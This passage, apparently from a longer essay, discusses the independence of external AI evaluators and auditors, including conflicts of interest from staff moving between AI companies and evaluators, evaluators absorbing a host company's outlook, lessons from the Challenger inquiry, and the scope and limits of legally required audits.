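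Evaluators can reply that a company wouldn't show a hostile outsider anything, and that a tactful report based on 1,300 transcripts is more useful than a harsh one written without seeing any. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this. OpenAI invited the investigators back after they had twice told it that its data might be incomplete, and they published an explanation of the attack that contradicts the company's. The reply is less convincing on the question of who was to blame, because evaluators can avoid giving offence by not raising it.

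People also move between companies and evaluators, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR. Former employees know where a company keeps its records and which questions its staff would find awkward. They may also have friends there, still own shares, or hope to return. Those who left in protest may be too eager to find fault. Evaluators can disclose these ties and keep people off reviews of their recent employers. A complete ban on hiring from AI companies would probably exclude too many qualified people, because few people elsewhere have worked on the kind of systems being evaluated.

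An evaluator who stays for months may gradually adopt the company's outlook, because she hears its reasons every day and its critics' objections much less often. She may also come to accept a risky practice because nothing went wrong the last few times, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring damage.

Short visits reduce this danger but increase the risk of misunderstanding. Until their third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a project phase, when it was part of an agent's name. The Challenger commission made a similar mistake about the word "waive", with worse consequences.

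Evaluators who stay longer can keep dated notes, rotate staff and have colleagues outside the company challenge their conclusions, much as Jarvers's supervisor did every week. These precautions help less if the evaluators already shared the host's assumptions when they arrived. Many evaluators probably belong to the same close networks in the AI safety community as the staff they assess. An evaluation team could include people from outside that community, such as accident investigators or auditors from other industries, though these outsiders would need longer to learn the technology.

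### Audits required by law

Illinois law will require audits from 2028. A legal duty could remove much of the discretion that OpenAI had in 2026, when it could have refused to admit anyone. It could also let auditors question the people who made a decision and publish their findings without the company's permission. An audit law will achieve more if it includes these powers. If a company may choose and pay its own auditor, the auditor will still have a reason to please the company, because a strict auditor can lose the contract to a lenient one.

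What an auditor can learn also depends on what the audit covers. AstraZeneca's voluntary audit, for example, did not test any AI models. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety framework could discover that the company launched a model before it had the required results, which would break the law in California, but might learn nothing about whether the framework was adequate.

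An audit on a fixed schedule could also miss a decision like the one on 27 June, unless the auditor happened to sample that alert. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations. A law could require this in addition to regular audits, so that a company could not decide after each incident whether outsiders should see its records.

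Official investigators can still get things wrong, as the hurried Challenger commission did. A legal deadline that is too short could cause the same kind of error in an audit.
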